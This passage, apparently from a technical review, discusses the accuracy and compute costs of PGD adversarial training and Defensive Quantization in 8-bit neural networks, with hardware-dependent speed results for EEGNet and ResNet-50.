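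PGD training still lowers a deployed network's accuracy on clean inputs. In Costa and Pinto's 8-bit networks, the loss was about six points on CIFAR-10 and one on the coffee images. If a developer chooses a larger network to recover that accuracy, every prediction takes more computation. Defensive Quantization also adds its extra computation during training, so any savings it offers over PGD training at prediction time come from quantization itself.

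Those savings depend on the hardware. The 8-bit EEGNet took 2.09 times as long per prediction as the full-precision version, probably because one of its layers fell back to 32-bit arithmetic and the device had to convert values back and forth. In Shin's tests, the 8-bit ResNet-50 ran 2.1 times as fast as the full-precision version on one ARM processor, but took 1.76 times as long on a desktop processor without the right integer instructions.
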